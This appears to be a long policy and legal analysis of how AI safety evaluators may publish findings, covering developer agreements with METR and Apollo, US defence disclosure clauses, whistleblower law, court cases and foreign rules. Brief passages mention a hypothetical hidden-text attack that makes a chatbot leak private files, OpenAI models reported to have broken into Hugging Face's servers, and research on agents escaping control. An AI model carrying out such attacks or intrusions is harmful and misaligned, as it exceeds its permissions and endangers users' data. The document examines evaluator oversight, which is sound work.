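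By late 2026 the debate had moved to embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with much better access than the public. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September, said evaluators should have full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. It also said developers shouldn't own or govern evaluators, be a significant source of their other business, or pay them in any way that depends on their findings. A university bound by the defence disclosure clause would not meet the condition on editorial control.

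The developers had publicly accepted much of this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them editorial independence. But two unnamed people told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict control over publications as late as 5 October (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*). Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

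The companies worried mainly that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to bar people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Like a nationality rule, this would limit who can do the testing, but it would exclude people because of their other work. That could be a serious limit in a field with so few experts, and it would make it harder for one person to compare how two companies handle the same risk.

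### Access and publication rights at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the nonprofit METR would get access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluator, as described in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*:

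- Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier.
- Those in the second get more information and don't need approval, but Anthropic can redact passages. The evaluators may challenge the redactions in public.
- METR is in the third, which combines much broader access with publication rights similar to the second tier's.

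Anthropic justifies the first tier as a way to build a working relationship with new evaluators, which is reasonable for a first project. But Anthropic decides who moves up to the second tier, so a new evaluator who wants to reach it has a reason to avoid upsetting the company.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors can see some of the same internal resources as OpenAI's researchers, such as source code, training data and unreleased versions of models. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that they got less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September.

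Apollo's terms with OpenAI are among the most detailed made public. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish a claim based on a conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can also disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm a point. Under the defence clause, by contrast, a contracting officer doesn't need a reason to refuse permission to publish.

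Formal rights don't remove all the pressure on evaluators. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's servers, their planned two-day visit grew to six days over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and OpenAI redacted some non-public information. They stood by their findings, but acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging other developers from inviting evaluators in after an accident, and that this worry had affected their drafting.

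Evaluators' funding can affect their independence too. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) pointed out that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's 12 member organisations share staff, board members and donors from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, and described close ties to the AI industry. These ties could bias evaluators in opposite directions, because donors who fear a catastrophe may reward alarming findings, while a company can withdraw access after a finding it dislikes. METR takes donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but developers have given it free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR uses some of this access for its own research and engineering, so losing it would disrupt that work as well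 as an evaluation.

### METR's reviews and the withheld evidence

METR's reports show that a company can let an evaluator see evidence and still withhold it from readers. METR staff member Lucas Sato said the redactions in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, such as details of a checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, hadn't affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* studied the risk of AI agents escaping control at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where noted, it found no redacted information that was important to its conclusions.

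On 20 October METR published a review of how Anthropic had assessed the risk of its models misbehaving in high-stakes settings. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the company's method but agreed that the risk was low.

METR published two more reports on Anthropic on 5 November, and this time the withheld material mattered more. For one of them, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR interviewed staff and analysed about 11 weeks of internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

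METR's companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

The public version of the risk report said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just under two, and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. However, Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from one indicator that the speed-up was 1.97. The public wording was accurate, but most readers would have guessed a lower number.

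Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

That is a real trade-off, and the government makes a similar argument for keeping its cyber tests secret. But secrecy also benefits a company with rivals, and outsiders can't judge whether each redaction was necessary. METR's agreement did let it disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. Its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The defence disclosure clause gives a contractor no right to make such disclosures.

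### The two sets of restrictions compared

| Restriction | What it blocks | Who can waive it | How long it lasts | Does the public learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence disclosure clause | Release of any unclassified information about the contract | Contracting officer | No end date | Rarely |
| Contract limit on foreign nationals | Work by some or all non-citizens | The sponsor | Usually as long as the project | Rarely, unless the solicitation is public |
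| Classification | Access by anyone without clearance | Officials with classification authority | Until declassification | Sometimes that secret work exists, but not the findings |
| Developer's terms of service | Forbidden kinds of testing | The developer | As long as the team uses the service | The terms are public, but suspensions often aren't |
| Anthropic's first tier | Publication of the report | Anthropic | Until Anthropic approves | Not necessarily |
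| METR's terms with Anthropic | Redacted passages | Anthropic | No public end date | Yes, METR can disclose and dispute redactions |
| Apollo's terms with OpenAI | Redacted passages, and claims based only on staff conversations | OpenAI | For such claims, until OpenAI confirms them or Apollo establishes them independently | Yes, Apollo can explain the effect |

As written, the best company terms are better for an evaluator than the defence disclosure clause. They limit what the company can remove and let the evaluator tell readers about any removals. But companies offer them to only a few chosen organisations and can decline to renew them. A university with a written determination that its work is fundamental research doesn't need the government's permission to publish, which gives it more freedom than METR has at Anthropic.

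### Which restriction does an evaluator meet first?

An evaluator with no government funding faces the company's restrictions first. When it tests a public model, the terms of service limit which attacks it can try, and the company can close its account. The company also decides whether to give it access to unreleased models. No contracting officer can restrict what it publishes, though export-control law still applies. METR was in this position in its work at Anthropic, as are the evaluators in most public disputes over independence.

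For an evaluator with government funding, the order in which restrictions apply depends on the model being tested. Suppose the university in the opening example tests the public version of a chatbot under a defence contract, and no one has determined that the work is fundamental research. Any nationality clause applies first, because it restricts who can join the team. The company's terms of service then limit the testing. When the team wants to publish, the contracting officer is likely to be the main obstacle, since terms of service mostly govern how people use a model, not what they write about it.

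If the same team gets an unreleased model on terms like Anthropic's first tier, it needs permission to publish from both the company and the officer. It can ask both at once, so if the company answers in three weeks and the officer in five, the team waits five weeks. Either one can stop the paper by refusing. Even if the company lets the team explain a redaction, the officer could object to the explanation.

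An evaluator needs a clearance to do classified work, which rules out almost everyone who isn't a citizen. The company may still control access to the model, as OpenAI does with the safety filters on its classified service. The company can't authorise the release of a classified finding, even if it wants other customers to know.

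## Can a contractor or researcher lawfully report a safety problem anyway?

A researcher under a publication restriction can still report a dangerous flaw to certain officials, and federal law forbids her employer from punishing her for it. This protection doesn't cover reports to the developer, the model's other customers, the press or the public. She needs permission to warn any of them, unless her contract already allows her to publish.

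### Who the whistleblower laws protect

Two nearly identical statutes protect employees of contractors, subcontractors, grantees and subgrantees. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 4701, covers work for the Defense Department and NASA. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4712, covers work for most civilian agencies.

Neither statute requires citizenship, so the two foreign students in the opening example qualify if the university employs them. The statutes don't define "employee". A student with a paid research post probably is one, but a student funded by an outside fellowship may not be.

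An employee may report what she "reasonably believes" is evidence of gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, a breach of law related to a contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. She may do so even if her belief turns out to be mistaken, and no agreement can waive her rights.

If her employer retaliates, she has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The agency can then order the employer to reinstate her with back pay. If the agency refuses, or has issued no order 210 days after she complained, she can sue and ask for a jury, but a three-month red-teaming project would be over by then.

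Title 10's whistleblower protection has large gaps. It covers employees but not their university, so an agency annoyed by a report could still choose another university next time. The statute also defines contractors and grantees by whether they hold a contract or a grant, and doesn't mention other transaction agreements, which the Pentagon has used with OpenAI. Staff working under such an agreement can't be sure that the statute covers them.

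The third gap is for intelligence work. Neither statute protects an employee of an intelligence agency's contractor who discloses a problem that relates to the agency's activities or that the employee discovered while working for the agency. If an intelligence agency such as the NSA had hired the six researchers, neither statute would protect them for reporting the hidden-text flaw, even though the flaw is in a chatbot that banks use. A separate law protects intelligence contractors' employees who report to certain officials, but it leaves enforcement to the president.

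Congress has come close to narrowing these gaps. On 21 May 2026, the Senate passed a bill that would remove the intelligence exception, protect contractors as well as their employees, and protect people who refuse an order to break the law (congress.wiki, *Senate Floor*, 2026). The House passed its version unanimously on 20 July, according to the National Whistleblower Center (2026). That version leaves out intelligence contractors, and FEDmanager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* reported that the two chambers still had to settle their differences.

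### What each recipient can do

| Recipient | Do the statutes protect the employee? | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|
| The employer's own compliance staff | Yes | Take the problem to the agency |
| Contracting officer | Yes | Alert the agency and the developer; approve a release |
| Inspector general | Yes | Investigate and demand records |
| GAO, Congress's audit office | Yes | Audit the agency, usually with a public report |
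| Member of Congress or committee staff | Yes | Question officials and hold hearings |
| Law enforcement, a court or a grand jury | Yes | Act if somebody may have broken the law |
| The developer | Only if it is her employer | Fix the model |
| Hospitals, banks, the press, the public | No | Protect themselves |

The people who can fix the model or stop relying on it are therefore mostly the ones she can't safely tell.

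The contracting officer is the obvious person to tell first. A subcontractor's employee can report a problem directly to the officer, even if the main contractor would prefer that she didn't. But the officer also decides whether the team may publish, and may work closely with the people who want to use the model.

Inspectors general are more independent of the programme. They can generally see all of their agency's records and can subpoena documents from contractors, so they can check whether the agency received a warning and ignored it. The defence disclosure clause shouldn't hinder such investigations.

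The Pentagon inspector general's office has limits too. The defense secretary can block some of its investigations that involve intelligence or operational plans, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed the inspector general along with more than a dozen other inspectors general.

GAO also has a legal right to agency records, and many negotiated contracts let it examine the contractor's records. It mostly does work that Congress requests, so it is better suited to investigating why an agency keeps buying unsafe models than to getting one model fixed quickly.

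### Reports to Congress after Executive Order 14438

Since 20 November 2026, going to Congress has been more complicated for the university than for the researcher. Executive Order 14438 directs contractors to tell the White House and their agency "immediately" about any congressional request concerning their work or communications with the executive branch, and to withhold communications that either considers privileged. A contractor that refuses could lose its contract or its eligibility for new ones.

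The order doesn't mention employees and can't override the two statutes, as the National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* points out, so the student can still take the flaw to a committee. If the committee then writes to the university for the transcripts, the university has to notify the White House.

It is less clear that the White House could withhold the transcripts. The order covers privileged communications, which might include an official's email explaining why the agency will use the model anyway, but a record of a chatbot's answers to a university's prompts doesn't seem to qualify.

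An official might also press the university to punish the student. The statutes forbid a reprisal even if the government requests it, unless the request is a mandatory directive within the official's authority. No court has decided whether an instruction under the new order could meet that test.

The university has less protection. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, called the order "clearly unconstitutional" in FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*. But she wrote that whistleblower law doesn't protect a contractor from losing its contract for cooperating with Congress. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Places Federal Contractors Between Congress And The Executive Branch* (2026) notes that the order doesn't override a congressional subpoena, so a university could face contempt proceedings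 if it obeys the White House and lose its contract if it obeys Congress.

### Is an AI flaw a "substantial and specific danger"?

Neither statute defines the phrase. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a case under the similar law for federal employees, an appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be.

A report that a model "may be misaligned" would probably fail that test. A report would certainly be specific if it stated that hidden text made the model send out private files in 30 of 100 trials, and that a named hospital has connected the same model to its email. It is harder to say whether leaked files endanger health or safety, or only privacy. The student's case would be much stronger if she showed that the same trick could change a drug dose in a patient's summary.

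The researcher may have an easier argument on other grounds. If a contractor hides failed tests that its contract requires it to report, that may be a violation of law related to the contract. If officials put the model into use after reading her warning, she could argue that their decision was gross mismanagement, though "gross" is a hard standard to meet.

The danger category matters for AI because a dangerous model may break no law. In 2024, employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Under these two statutes, an evaluator with government funding can be protected for reporting a danger even if it isn't illegal.

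### Confidentiality agreements

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's standard clause 52.203-19, *Prohibition on Requiring Certain Internal Confidentiality Agreements or Statements* (2017), bars contractors from requiring employees or subcontractors to sign or obey internal agreements that stop them from lawfully reporting waste, fraud or abuse to a designated investigator, such as an inspector general. Contractors must also tell employees and subcontractors that any such terms in older agreements no longer apply.

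The clause is narrower than the whistleblower statutes. It doesn't mention dangers to health or safety, and it protects reports to investigators but not to Congress. It also leaves in force the forms that protect classified information.

It also doesn't cancel the defence disclosure clause, because it exempts confidentiality agreements that people sign "at the behest of a Federal agency". It might still help a subcontractor whose main contractor has added its own restrictions. If the Pentagon only requires approval for public releases, but the main contractor also forbids calls to the inspector general, the exemption might not cover that extra ban because the Pentagon didn't require it.

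### The AI whistleblower bill and state laws

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect people at AI companies whether or not the company has a government contract. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. He tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

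The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies. They could report security lapses that might let someone steal AI technology, violations of federal law, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. An evaluator hired by a developer might count as an independent contractor, but a university team paid by an agency to test the developer's model probably would not.

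Late amendments to SB 53, California's frontier AI law, narrowed who qualifies for its whistleblower protections, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The protections mainly cover a frontier developer's own employees whose job is to deal with critical safety incidents, and they don't cover an outside red team.

New York may be more useful to outsiders. Its attorney general has opened a confidential portal for people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies, and its RAISE Act will require large developers to report safety incidents from 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*. A state attorney general's office is arguably a "law enforcement agency" under the federal statutes, so a contractor's employee might be protected if she reported a flaw there, though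 she should ask a lawyer first.

These state laws may not last. A federal proposal would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, though it had not reached the House floor by September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Would the restriction survive in court?

Stanford University won the closest case, *Board of Tr. of Leland Stanford Un. v. Sullivan* (1991), in the US District Court for the District of Columbia. A federal heart institute had offered Stanford $1.5 million for research on an artificial heart device. According to the Los Angeles Times (1991), the contract required the institute's approval before anyone released "preliminary unvalidated findings" that could harm the public or the agency. Philip Oyer, the lead researcher, worried that he might not be allowed to disagree publicly with the majority view of the results.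 Stanford refused the clause and sued.

Judge Harold Greene ruled that the clause violated the right to free speech and ordered the government to award the contract without it, according to the Stanford University News Service's *U.S. District Court Rules Against Censorship of Research Data*. The government had relied on *Rust v. Sullivan*, a Supreme Court decision from earlier that year that let it bar staff at federally funded family-planning projects from discussing abortion within those projects. Greene found Stanford's clause broader because the staff in *Rust* could still say what they liked outside the project, whereas Oyer couldn't discuss his findings anywhere.

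An AI evaluator could use the same reasoning against the defence disclosure clause, which covers all unclassified information about the contract and sets no standard for when the officer may refuse disclosure. But a district court's ruling doesn't bind other judges, even in the same district. The defence department would also argue that the university could have asked for a fundamental-research determination.

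The government would probably cite *Snepp v. United States* (1980) in that argument. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had promised to let the agency review anything he wrote about it, but he published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government didn't claim in the case that the book contained classified information, but the Supreme Court enforced the agreement anyway and awarded the government his profits.

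*Snepp* would count heavily against a cleared evaluator who publishes without the review she agreed to. It fits a university team testing an ordinary chatbot much less well, because the Court stressed Snepp's position of trust and his access to secrets. But unlike Stanford, which objected before signing, the team signed the contract, took the money and objected later, and a judge may have little sympathy for that.

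In the third case, *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), groups fighting AIDS abroad challenged a law that required them to adopt a policy opposing prostitution in order to get federal money. The Supreme Court ruled for the groups, holding that the government may decide what its money pays for but can't use it to control what recipients say outside the funded programme.

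That decision would be of little help to the university in publishing tests the agency paid for, but it would help if the agency tried to block publication of separate, privately funded tests of a rival model. The defence clause could lead to that dispute because it also covers "any program related to this contract". A British testing group working from London would have a weaker claim, since the Court held in 2020 that the American groups' foreign affiliates had no free-speech rights under the US Constitution for their work abroad.

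Under these precedents, a university has a respectable case if it refuses an approval clause for unclassified research, but a poor one if it has already signed. Either way, it would wait a long time for a ruling. Stanford's case was docketed in 1990, and the university won in September 1991.

### Freedom of information requests

A researcher outside the contract can ask the agency for its test results under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency can withhold classified information and confidential business information, as it did in the lawsuit over the AI testing framework. Since the Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, an agency no longer has to show that releasing business information would cause competitive harm. It can generally withhold information that the company keeps private and gave to the government on the understanding that it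 would stay private, which includes most of a developer's safety documents.

A CUI marking isn't an exemption by itself, so the agency still has to find one that applies. The act also covers only agency records, so transcripts that a university produced with federal money and kept on its own servers generally aren't covered unless the agency has obtained them.

A successful request can also help the red team, because the defence clause's public-domain exception lets the team discuss the contents of a test report once the agency has released it publicly.

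### Telling the developer

Security researchers usually handle a flaw through coordinated disclosure, telling the vendor privately and allowing time for a fix before they publish. For ordinary software, 90 days is a common limit. Addressing a hidden-text attack may take longer, because the developer can often make such attacks less likely to work but can't rule them out.

Under the defence clause, a contractor needs approval even to call the developer privately, and the developer's safe-harbour promise doesn't change that. The simplest solution is for the agency to make the call, since the clause binds the contractor, not the agency. But the agency may have reasons not to. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to tell a vendor about a software flaw or keep it for intelligence use, and it isn't clear whether that process would cover a hidden-text attack.

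### The hidden-text flaw under three sets of terms

Under open terms, the six researchers are free to warn the developer and the hospitals, so they don't need the whistleblower laws. Those laws wouldn't protect the student if the university punished her for calling the developer.

If the project involves CUI and no fundamental-research determination covers it, the team should report the flaw to the contracting officer in writing. In the same letter, it should request approval to tell the developer, warn the hospitals and submit a paper, listing each as a separate release. It should also ask the agency to contact the developer itself in the meantime. Leaving the CUI out of the report would make approval easier, and the team can probably describe the flaw in the public model without it.

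If nothing happens, any of the team's employees can go to the inspector general, GAO or Congress. The rules on controlled unclassified information (CUI) don't change whistleblower protections, but anyone who reports should still send controlled documents through a secure channel. The Chinese student can report what he found in the public model even if he was never allowed to see the agency's documents. None of them may post the attack online, however long the officer takes to respond.

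Under classified terms, only the cleared citizens will know about the flaw. They can report it over secure systems to officials with the right clearance and a need to know. Title 41 expressly gives no new right to disclose classified information, and telling the developer's uncleared engineers could be a crime. The researchers can challenge the classification or ask for an unclassified warning that describes the flaw in the commercial model but omits where they tested it. If the customer is the NSA, the researchers should get advice on the separate intelligence rules before reporting anything outside the agency.

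## How do other governments write these terms?

The United Kingdom, the European Union, Australia and Canada generally want publicly funded research published, with exceptions for security. Their rules on who may take part differ from the American ones more than their publication rules do. The EU also asks AI developers to give outside evaluators access and let them publish.

### Delayed publication in Britain

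In 2015 the charity Sense about Science asked Stephen Sedley, a former appeal court judge, to find out how often British departments held back research they had commissioned. *Missing Evidence* (Sedley, 2016) found no recent evidence that departments had suppressed research indefinitely, but good evidence that they had delayed it. One witness described a 200-page report on mental health that was delayed because two pages linked depression to the recession and clashed with a major speech on the economy.

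The official rules already favoured publication. A 2015 protocol promised "prompt release of all government research and analysis" in the social sciences. Principles from 2010 required departments to publish scientific advice unless there was an overriding reason not to, such as national security or the risk of helping someone commit a crime. The risk of aiding a crime could justify withholding a working attack on a chatbot, but would hardly justify withholding the fact that the chatbot has a flaw.

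England's chief medical officer told the inquiry that clearer guidance had largely solved the problem. Sedley accepted that departments probably published most outside research without undue delay, but he couldn't check because only four of 24 departments supplied full lists of their studies. The defence ministry's research laboratory, which had about 1,000 studies running in any year, said it might need 160 working days to find the details.

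Sedley recommended that research contracts include a clear commitment to prompt publication, and that the two sides agree in advance on the form of the report and the length of any review. A red team with such a contract could give the model's developer a firm publication date, which it can't do under the American defence disclosure clause.

Nicola Blackwood, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, argued that the government should sometimes release critical findings together with its response, particularly if they affect public safety. Sedley also made an exception for public safety. Coordinated disclosure, which delays publication to allow time for a fix, rests on similar reasoning. A contract could allow that kind of delay without letting the government hold findings back until a convenient time.

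In answer to a question about the report, Lord Young of Cookham told the House of Lords that departments could already publish on GOV.UK and that officials were making information there easier to find (Hansard, *Wednesday 28th June 2017*, 2017). That would help people find published reports, but it wouldn't give a contractor a right to publish.

### What UK AISI publishes and whom it hires

AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) said the institute aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results. The institute would restrict proprietary, sensitive and national security information, and keep its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests. The statement doesn't mention whether developers may review a draft. A developer would probably have some say over what counts as proprietary, but the statement doesn't give it the right to block publication of a bad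 score.

This policy's 2024 wording gives the institute a lot of discretion, including over whether to name the models it tests. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) reported that the institute's first results, released that May, called the five models red, purple, green, blue and yellow, so a hospital couldn't have used them to choose a supplier. By 2026 the institute was naming Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in its account of a test that had gone wrong.

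The institute also funds outside research through a program launched in March 2025, which AISI's *Grants* says offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project to universities and nonprofits in Britain and abroad. Recipients must report on their progress and meet the institute regularly, and it pays them monthly in arrears as they reach milestones. *Grants* doesn't list approval of publications as a requirement, but each project's grant agreement contains the binding terms, so a researcher should check it before applying.

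The institute buys evaluation work through a government-wide purchasing scheme for AI. Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* records that 18 organisations bid for one contract in 2025, 13 of them small or medium-sized. The entry requirements evidently didn't put off every small evaluator, though the notice doesn't show how many decided not to bid.

The institute's hiring rules are much more open than those for cleared work in the United States. According to AISI's *Careers*, the institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. Non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. Some jobs need no security vetting. The two lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years' recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten.

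A Canadian red-teamer who moved to London last month could therefore take some technical jobs straight away and might qualify for more in two years. The most sensitive work is mostly closed to foreigners. AISI's advertisement for a chemical and biological *Research Scientist* required the highest level of vetting, which it described as "largely restricted to UK nationals".

### European research money and export law

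Horizon Europe is the EU's research funding programme for 2021 to 2027. Its founding regulation requires recipients to share their results as soon as feasible, subject to security rules, intellectual property and other legitimate interests. The standard grant agreement normally requires a partner to give the other partners 15 days' notice before publishing. They can object if they show that publication would significantly harm their legitimate interests. An ordinary project doesn't need the European Commission's permission to publish.

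The regulation lets the Commission restrict participation in calls that concern the EU's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security. The Commission can limit these calls to organisations established in member states, or in member states and particular countries outside the EU. In exceptional cases it can also exclude organisations in Europe that are under foreign control.

These limits depend on where an organisation is established and who controls it, not on its employees' nationalities. A Chinese doctoral student at a Dutch university could work on a project that excluded a testing nonprofit in London, unless the project had separate security rules. A US contract clause against foreign nationals would more likely exclude the student.

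European export law has a narrower research exemption than American law, whose definition of fundamental research includes applied work. The EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses) exempts "basic scientific research", which can't be aimed mainly at a practical goal. British rules use the same concept. Red-teaming a chatbot has a practical goal, so it probably wouldn't qualify.

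A European team would need the exemption less often. The EU and Britain mainly control technology that leaves their territory and have no general equivalent of the American deemed-export rule. A professor in Paris can usually explain a technique to a foreign student in the same room without an export licence. Britain does, however, require students and researchers from many countries to get a certificate before they come to work in certain sensitive subjects.

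### The AI Office's staff and contractors

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, has a stricter nationality rule for its staff than UK AISI does. The Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertised about 40 posts for 2027, including specialists to evaluate and red-team models, and required every applicant to be an EU citizen. The contracts last one year at first and six years at most.

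The independent experts who led drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's code for AI developers had already called recruitment a weakness. In a July 2025 statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, they urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and change its hiring rules. They cited UK AISI as the model because it had approached experts directly, paid them well and hired them quickly.

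The Commission can get around its citizenship rule by hiring contractors. It offered €9.08 million, in six lots, for help evaluating models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. SecureBio (2026) announced that it belonged to the consortium that won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Both SecureBio and FAR.AI, which leads the consortium, are American. SecureBio had earlier won a contract with CAISI, so it is one of the few evaluators that could compare the two governments' terms from experience.

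The European Commission's tender notice *Technical Assistance for AI Safety* calls for new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission". Keeping the test questions private stops developers from training on them but also prevents other researchers from rerunning the tests. It is unclear from the notice whether contractors may publish their results.

Article 78 of the AI Act also requires everyone involved in applying the act to keep information confidential, including trade secrets and source code. A contractor therefore couldn't publish a developer's private training notes. The duty is a weaker reason to withhold a failure rate that the contractor measured on a public model, although the contract might still forbid releasing it.

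### The EU code on external evaluators

The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires developers to have independent outsiders evaluate the models it covers, in addition to doing their own testing. It exempts a model that is at least as safe as another that has already passed the process or was on the market before the code. It also exempts a developer that searches early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and still can't find a qualified evaluator, but that developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

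The code is specific about what evaluators should get:

- They need adequate access, which can include the version with the fewest safeguards and the model's written reasoning.
- They need enough time, and the code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.
- The developer can't store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission.
- They need relevant expertise, good information security and, if they see commercial secrets, an agreement to protect them. The code doesn't list nationality among the qualifications.

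The code's rules for testing after release, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, give evaluators more protection. The developer must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the model and may not retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing it or publishing findings. Evaluators must not deliberately cause disruption, misuse confidential user data, or make threats, and they must follow the developer's disclosure procedure.

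That procedure can't allow the developer to delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after learning of a finding, unless a longer wait is "exceptionally necessary". An evaluator that reported a flaw on Monday 1 June could normally publish by mid-July. The exception covers findings whose release would materially increase the risk, and developers and evaluators may well disagree about when it applies.

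The 30-day limit is in the section on testing after release, not in the rules for pre-release evaluations. Under those rules, a developer must give the AI Office any available reports from outside evaluators, while respecting confidentiality and leaving the evaluators in control of publishing their findings. The public may get only a summary, with sensitive details removed, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

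The code also defines independence only in relation to the developer. An evaluator can't depend on the company financially or for its management, and must reach its conclusions free from the company's control. A university that needs a contracting officer's permission to publish would still meet that definition. The code binds the companies that sign it, so it wouldn't override an officer who refused permission.

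### Australia and Canada

Australia adopted something close to the American deemed-export rule in its Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024. The act took effect on 1 September 2024, and its new offences applied from 1 March 2025. Giving a foreign person controlled technology inside Australia can now require a permit, and doing so without a required permit carries a maximum penalty of ten years in prison. Permanent residents don't count as foreign, and the act exempts citizens of Britain, the United States and 25 other listed countries. A German student in Sydney would therefore be exempt, but not a Chinese student.

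The new offences don't apply to fundamental research, which the act defines much as American rules do. The definition excludes research whose disclosure is restricted for the security or defence of Australia or any other country.

If a US defence contractor hired a university in Melbourne and included the disclosure clause in the subcontract, the university could therefore lose the Australian exemption as well as the American one. It would then have to check whether the work involved controlled technology before letting a Chinese student take part.

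Canada's Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern has applied to the main federal research grants since 1 May 2024. It denies funding to a project that aims to advance a listed technology, and the list includes AI, if anyone working on the grant is currently affiliated with or supported by a listed foreign institution with military or state security ties.

Eligibility under the Canadian policy depends on a researcher's affiliations, not citizenship. A Chinese citizen whose only affiliation is with the University of Toronto can take part, but a Canadian with a second position at a listed university can't. The policy is also ambiguous about safety testing. A project that invents a new way to train models clearly aims to advance AI, but one that runs existing attacks on a commercial chatbot might only be using it. The policy doesn't restrict publication.

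### Which differences are real?

| Foreign term | Nearest American term | Is the difference real? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI publishes a "select portion" of results | CAISI's practice until June 2026 | Mostly wording, since officials choose what to release |
| UK AISI hires almost any nationality for technical jobs | Citizens-only clearances | Yes, except for the most sensitive work |
| European law exempts only basic science | Fundamental research, including applied work | Yes, but Europe controls less sharing inside its borders |
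| Horizon Europe can exclude organisations by country | Contract limits on foreign nationals | Yes, because foreign staff at eligible organisations can still take part |
| Australia exempts fundamental research | The American export exclusion | Mostly wording |
| Canada refuses grants over listed affiliations | The 2026 Pentagon and National Science Foundation bans | Mostly wording |
| The EU code limits publication delays to 30 business days | No equivalent in the defence disclosure clause | Yes, but the limit binds companies, not governments |

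No country seems to have measured whether its terms lead to better evaluations. A fair comparison would require data on how many serious flaws evaluators found, how many they published and how long publication took. Sedley couldn't even get a complete list of studies from most British departments.

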